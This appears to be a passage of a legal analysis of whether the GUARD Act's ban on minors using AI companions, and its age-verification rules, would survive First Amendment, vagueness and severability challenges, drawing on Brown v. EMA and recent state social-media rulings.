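The closest precedent for the ban on minors is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned selling or renting violent video games to minors, in a law that borrowed phrases from the test for material obscene for minors. The Court struck it down 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that violence is not obscenity, and that California could not create a new category of speech forbidden only to children. He added that the law might have fared better if America had a long tradition of restricting children's access to violent stories.

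The United States has no tradition of restricting children's access to AI companions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California argued that video games were different because the player takes part, but Justice Scalia answered that readers have long been able to choose their own path through a story. An AI companion is far more interactive than a 2011 video game, since it answers the child personally and can remember her. A court might consider this a difference in kind, but *Brown* makes it harder for the government to defend the requirement on interactivity alone.

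California also admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between games and harm, and most of its studies had serious flaws. The GUARD Act's sponsors have better evidence in the form of transcripts in which chatbots respond terribly to suicidal children. But those transcripts concern particular products, while the bill bars all AI companions.

The bill is also stricter than California's law in one respect. California's law let parents buy violent games for their children, but under the GUARD Act, parents could not let their children use AI companions.

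Supporters have some reason to hope that the Court would now depart from *Brown*. Of the five justices in the *Brown* majority, only Kagan and Sotomayor remain on the Court, and both dissented in *Paxton*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted to strike down California's law only because it was too vague, and warned against assuming that new technology is just like old media. Still, *Brown* remains binding on lower courts.

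*Paxton* and *Brown* together suggest that the age check's constitutionality depends on the ban's. If Congress may keep minors away from AI companions, it can probably require proof of age to enforce the ban. Otherwise, adults would be proving their age to enforce an unconstitutional rule.

### Social media and app stores

Recent cases about social media and app stores show how lower courts apply these precedents outside pornography. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026) lists litigation over children and social media in 14 states. The table gives the last known status of six important examples, including one about app stores.

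| Law | Requirement | Ruling | Can the state enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mississippi | Age checks, and parental consent for minors' accounts | Supreme Court declined to intervene, August 2025 | Yes, while the case continues |
| Florida | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court lifted a block, November 2025 | Yes, while the case continues |
| Texas (app stores) | Age checks, and parental consent for minors' downloads | Trial judge blocked it, December 2025 | Probably, since May 2026 |
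| Virginia | One-hour default daily limit for under-16s | Trial judge blocked it, February 2026 | No |
| Ohio | Parental consent for accounts under 16 | Appeals court upheld it, June 2026 | Not yet |
| Tennessee | Age checks, and parental consent for minors' accounts | Appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider a block, August 2026 | Yes, unless the judge blocks it |

In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed to leave the law in force for now, but wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. The Florida decision is more helpful to the GUARD Act's defenders. The appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny after finding that the law was probably content-neutral, since it covers platforms with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay.

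The Ohio ruling is the best precedent for the bill because it upheld a restriction on minors even under strict scrutiny. The court was divided, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. The majority distinguished *Brown* on the evidence, citing the Surgeon General and researchers who had found a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression. Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026) objects that the Surgeon General's own report says there is no evidence of causation. The objection is serious because California lost *Brown* partly for lack of causal evidence. But if other courts adopted the Ohio standard, the evidence on AI companions could well be enough.

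Even so, Ohio's law leaves the decision to parents, and a court could uphold parental consent without accepting a ban that parents can't lift. The ruling is also not final. In August the appeals court said Ohio could not yet enforce the law, as MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reports. NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) describes an October filing that previews its petition. If the justices take the case, their decision could matter more to the GUARD Act than any chatbot ruling so far.

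In the Tennessee case, the trial judge refused to block the law because NetChoice had not shown that its members faced irreparable harm. The appeals court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment.

In Virginia, by contrast, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's one-hour default limit, finding that NetChoice was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim (Kalau, 2026). The finding is preliminary, and the law could still survive.

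In the app-store case, Judge Robert Pitman compared the Texas law to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. The comparison would also apply to age checks for a general assistant, which can discuss nearly anything. His order blocking the law seems to have ended by late May 2026, when Google began sending age signals for new accounts in Texas.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* cites state laws on social media and app stores as evidence that age checks face "a steep constitutional hurdle". That fairly described the trial courts' rulings, but appeals courts have been much more willing to let states enforce such laws.

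### How each text would fare

The introduced text would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. It would make about half of American adults prove their age, many of them only to search the web or fix code. That burden is hard to describe as necessary for ordinary chatbots, since the check would not keep minors out of them. Section 6 bars minors only from AI companions. The clause putting every user through every check would make the requirement harder to defend. These objections apply equally to the House bill. R Street was therefore right that the introduced text had serious First Amendment problems.

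The reported text has better prospects because each age check at least helps enforce the ban on companions. If a court accepted that the bill regulates conduct, the government would have to show that the ban did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It could defend the ban on romantic companions fairly well, but would have more trouble explaining why a 17-year-old should be barred from telling a general assistant about a bad day.

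Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to show that no less restrictive method would work, which is difficult when Congress is itself considering alternatives. A Senate committee has approved a rival bill based on family accounts and parental consent, and other proposals would limit what chatbots may say to minors instead of barring minors from using them. Ambrose recommends transparency rules, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. *If You Love Something, Let It Go* (Pedro, 2025) proposes replacing mandatory age limits with a legal immunity inspired by the one that protects websites from liability for users' posts. The government could answer that few parents use the controls they already have, but in *Brown*, Scalia dismissed a similar argument about the video game industry's voluntary ratings, writing that closing a modest remaining gap was hardly a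 compelling interest.

A court that follows *Brown* would probably strike down the ban on minors, which would remove most of the reason for checking adults' ages, while one that follows the Ohio ruling might uphold both the ban and the age checks. Because the GUARD Act would be a federal law, challengers could sue outside the Sixth Circuit, for example in California, where several large providers have their headquarters.

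The choice of plaintiff matters too. In the Ohio case, the majority thought NetChoice was the wrong party to assert the rights of its members' young users, while Conway let Character.AI assert its users' rights. A careful challenge would include a provider, an adult who refuses to show an ID and a teenager. It would also focus on particular products. Under *Moody*, anyone challenging a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones, and the ban on sexual companions would have some valid applications.

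### Vagueness

A law can also be invalid because people can't tell what it forbids, or because officials could enforce it however they like. Courts demand more clarity when a law affects speech, since people who are unsure what it forbids will avoid saying things it allows. EFF argues that the bill as introduced would lead to censorship because it combines vague language with steep fines.

The reported text defines a companion in more detail but leaves terms such as "social entity" and "sustained" open to interpretation, so providers have good reason to read them cautiously to avoid penalties.

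A company whose product clearly falls within a law usually can't challenge the law as vague because it is unclear for others. Character.AI's personas plainly fit the definition, so its vagueness challenge would probably fail. A provider of a general assistant would have a much better case, partly because the sponsors haven't said whether ChatGPT is covered. A judge could avoid the problem by reading the definition narrowly.

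The "reasonable certainty" standard for age checks is less vulnerable, because courts already apply it in contract cases.

The committee also narrowed the criminal offences. Reason Foundation had criticised the introduced text for punishing design choices that created only a possibility of harm. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* objected to the words "encourage" and "promote", which could cover protected speech. That objection has some support in case law. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld a ban on assisting it. The reported text would be easier to defend, although a court might still question whether "induces" covers too much.

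### What would remain if the age checks fell

The committee added a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they find part of it unconstitutional. Courts usually try to keep the rest even without such a clause, but having one makes that more likely.

The severability clause in the reported text also covers applications of a provision "to any person or circumstance". A judge could therefore block the age checks for general assistants and leave them in force for romantic or sexual companions. This compromise is plausible for a court that gave weight to both *Brown* and *Paxton*. But judges can't rewrite a law, and they might decide that its definition of a companion draws no clear line between the two.

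If a court struck down all the age checks, the ban on minors would remain law but have almost no effect. Section 6 applies only when the "age verification process described in section 5(b)" determines that a user is a minor. Without that process, nothing would trigger the ban, even if a girl told her AI companion that she was 13. Congress could have avoided this by also barring users whom a provider knows to be minors.

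If a court struck down the age checks, the requirement to open an account could survive because it is in a separate subsection. But it would serve little purpose without the checks, and the court might strike down both.

The disclosures would probably last longer, although they could also be challenged. The government can often require businesses to state plain facts about their products, and "this is an AI system" is a plain fact. The notice that a chatbot does not provide medical or psychological services is more vulnerable to challenge because it may be untrue for some products. NetChoice is already suing New York over mental-health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls them an attempt to make websites the state's mouthpieces, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar law in Colorado.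 Those warnings concern disputed claims about harm, so the cases threaten the GUARD Act's statement about AI much less than a health warning.

The criminal offences would also remain, but providers would no longer have a federal duty to find out which of their users were minors.
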